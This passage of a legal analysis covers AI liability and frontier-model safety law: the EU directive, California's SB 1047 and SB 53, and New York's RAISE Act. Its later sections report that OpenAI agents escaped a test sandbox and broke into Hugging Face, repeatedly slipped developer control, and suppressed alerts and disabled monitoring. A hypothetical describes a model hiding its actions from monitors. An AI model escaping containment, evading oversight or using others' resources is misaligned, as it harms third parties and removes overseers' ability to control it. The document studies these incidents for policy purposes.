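Only natural persons can claim under Article 5, although a body acting for several victims, or an insurer that has paid a victim, may bring the case. Article 6 covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used even partly for such purposes. If a computer worm wipes a family's photographs and a firm's accounts, only the family can claim.

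Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability under the directive, so the women rejected by the hiring software in the previous section get no compensation under it, however clear the pattern of discrimination. These gaps weaken the incentive to test, because in the earlier invented example strict liability made testing worthwhile only if victims recovered more than 30% of their losses.

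Claimants must also sue within three years of when they knew, or should reasonably have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible, so the directive holds victims to a standard of constructive knowledge. Their rights normally expire ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's open-source diagnostic model into a product, the company is liable for the model and the volunteer is not. Software can be commercial even if it is given away. The preamble treats software supplied in exchange for personal data as commercial unless the data is used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

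A separate AI Liability Directive would have filled some of these gaps. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 to cover fault-based claims, which can include discrimination claims. Courts could have ordered providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and could have presumed that a provider who refused had breached its duty of care. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A rejected job applicant must still rely on discrimination law and her own country's rules on disclosure.

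### A malfunction doctrine for negligence

American judges could help claimants in a similar way without new legislation. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main basis of liability for developers of general-purpose models, but proposes adding a malfunction doctrine like the one in US product liability law. The doctrine would let a claimant put the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless if the model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety.

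This resembles the directive's presumption for obvious malfunctions but is weaker. A European court must presume the defect unless the defendant rebuts it, whereas an American jury could still find for the developer. A developer could also defend itself by showing that it had tested carefully, which is no defence under the directive if the product was defective. Neither rule would help the cancer patient much, because a single missed tumour is not an obvious malfunction.

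Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, and that no change to the liability rules will fully fix this. Government bodies or neutral experts should therefore have the power to ensure that developers investigate properly. The directive has the same weakness, because Article 9 turns a company's test results into potential evidence against it. The AI Act offsets this for high-risk systems, because Article 72 obliges providers to collect data that a court can order them to disclose. Makers of most other software have no comparable duty and may still prefer not to investigate.

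## California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California nearly imposed a duty to test, which the EU's product liability law lacks. In August 2024 the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have required developers of the largest AI models to find out whether those models could cause a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which makes large developers publish a safety plan and follow it, but mostly lets them decide what to test.

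### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train, along with some modified versions of them. It addressed "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes by an AI acting with little human oversight, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Other harms of similar gravity were included too.

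SB 1047 would have required a developer to have a way to shut a model down, and a written safety protocol with a testing procedure, before training it. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". The developer would also have had to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

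The bill also required reasonable care in building safeguards, and it prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have considered how rigorously a developer had investigated the risks when judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement describing the testing it was based on. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General.

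The Attorney General could seek a fine from a developer for violating these duties only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer skipped the assessment and no such harm or threat resulted, the main remedy was a court order.

### The veto and the replies

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols. But he objected to selecting models by their cost and size, arguing that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and was not based on an empirical analysis of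 how AI capabilities were developing. None of these objections was to compulsory testing itself.

Newsom claimed that SB 1047 applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. This understates the assessment and audit requirements, but it is a reasonable answer to Newsom's claim. The tests concerned critical harms, so a company would not have had to test how well its model summarised emails.

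After the veto, Newsom convened a working group, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047 that attempts to put those recommendations into law. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, one draft still required annual outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own protocols. The final law does not require audits.

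SB 53 did not resolve Newsom's first objection to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

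### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It deals with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

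Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including assessing dangerous capabilities, using outside evaluators, and identifying safety incidents. They must comply with the framework and review it at least once a year. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report summarising the risk assessments they carried out under the framework and what those assessments found. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses.

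Some risks arise before release, while a company is using a model internally. Large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

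- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

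The whistleblower rules help where knowledge is scattered across a large company, because they make it harder for executives to claim they didn't know about concerns reported to them. Large developers must let safety staff raise concerns anonymously, and must pass those concerns to officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused of wrongdoing.

### Does SB 53 require any test?

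SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's instruction to assess each model before release. Its closest requirement is that a developer's framework describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The framework must also cover safeguards based on "the results of assessments", which presupposes that the developer does assessments. A developer whose framework said it did none would therefore probably be breaking the law.

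Beyond that minimum, the developer decides which capabilities to test for, how thoroughly to test and what result counts as dangerous. Once it publishes those choices, they bind it, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it skips a test it promised. The developer can change the framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

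A cautious lawyer has a reason to keep a company's SB 53 framework vague, because the company might break any specific promise in it. The duty to summarise "any assessment" of internal use has a similar drawback. A company that makes no assessment has nothing to send, and disclosure duties of this kind can discourage testing. The framework must cover internal use, which limits the problem, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard for that assessment. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them.

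### When the deadline starts

New York has since passed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definition of a critical safety incident but not its reporting trigger.

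| Law | Deadline | Reporting trigger |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 72 hours | "learning of" the incident, or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has occurred |
| SB 53 | 15 days | "discovering" the incident |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | "a determination" that the incident has occurred, or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has |

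"Learning of" an incident and "discovering" it mean much the same. Both ordinarily require actual knowledge, and SB 53 doesn't add "or should have discovered". The important difference is that SB 53 lacks the phrase about reasonable belief. Under that phrase, the duty to report applies once a developer knows the facts, even if it hasn't drawn the obvious conclusion from them. New York needed the phrase more than California did in 2024, because a company could otherwise put off a formal "determination" for as long as it liked. The law firm Davis Polk overlooks this difference when it treats New York's shorter deadline as the notable change from SB 53 and calls the reporting criteria "otherwise the same".

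Suppose an engineer reading logs on 5 May finds strong evidence that a model has been hiding its actions from the company's monitors. The safety team confirms this on 12 May, and on 20 May the lawyers conclude that it is a critical safety incident. In New York the report would be due on 8 May if the logs were enough for a reasonable belief. In California the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the lawyers reached their conclusion, which would make the report due on 4 June. The state could answer that the company discovered it on 12 May or earlier, and SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes.

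If nobody reads the logs, none of the three deadlines starts. The AI Act's incident rule has the same weakness, but Article 72 makes up for it by requiring monitoring. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement, although a developer that promises monitoring in its framework must carry it out.

### Penalties and confidentiality

A large developer that fails to report an incident, publish a required document or follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they do not face this penalty.

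SB 53's fines are small for companies of this size. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $100 million on computing could have owed up to $10 million for a first harmful violation and $30 million for a later one. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the invented example from the first section, a duty to test and report worked only if the expected fine exceeded $4 million. A single penalty under SB 53 would be less than that even if the state caught every offender, though the state might count several violations in one case.

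The public will learn little from individual incident reports, because California's public records law does not apply to them. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal through which developers and members of the public submit the reports. Officials may pass them to other state bodies and to the federal government. Cal OES must also produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to a state list of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summaries will cover only incidents that somebody reported and Cal OES reviewed, so a low number could mean either that few incidents occurred or that developers did not notice them.

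### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public allegation of a violation came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework requires at that level.

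OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the framework requires those safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not found such autonomy in this model. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, though Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that it was. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no public ruling appears to have followed.

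OpenAI also told Nolan that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. So on OpenAI's reading, whether the safeguards are compulsory depends on a capability that it cannot reliably detect. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule the capability out, since an earlier and weaker model already led the field at completing tasks autonomously. A framework that required safeguards unless tests had ruled out the danger would give the developer a reason to improve its tests, but SB 53 lets developers decide whether their frameworks require this.

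### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. According to *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* by KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state, because the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

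KQED is probably right about the result, but its explanation is too broad. There are no reports that the break-in injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage, so most of the definition does not apply. But the clause on deceptive models does not require injury. It excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI's better argument is that escaping through a software flaw does not necessarily involve deceiving the developer. The state would also have to show that the episode materially increased catastrophic risk.

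It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report with Cal OES anyway. According to KQED, the company told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities but didn't say which ones.

SB 1047 would probably have required a report. Its definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and critical failures of technical controls, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. New York's law would not have required one, because its definition is the same as SB 53's. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong but that the work is not finished.

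### California's suit against OpenAI

After opening an investigation and serving a subpoena, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that violate other statutes. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

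Bonta alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Which of the two it did could matter, because if staff recognised the signs and chose not to follow them up, that comes close to willful blindness, whereas if they failed to notice them, the company was careless at most. OpenAI has said that it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, which Bonta treats as evidence of poor monitoring.

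According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 required OpenAI to report those episodes only if they injured someone or involved the kind of deception the law describes. Bonta also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and of answering subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. In October, Boone reports, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That behavior looks closer to the deception SB 53 describes than the Hugging Face break-in does.

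OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July and its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with the Attorney General. The court has not yet ruled on any of these points.

### Federal action

Federal action does not appear to have changed SB 53 so far. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) predicted that the order would hit California hardest, and Davis Polk notes that it raised the possibility of lawsuits against states. By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California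 Makeover* (2026).

In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as those on AI development, a description that fits SB 53. In late October the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, and the court fight was over Colorado's statute, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

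SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also allows Cal OES to accept compliance with an equally strict federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own, but no such rule existed when Davis Polk compared the two state laws. If Congress preempts SB 53 without creating one, no federal reporting duty will replace the state's.
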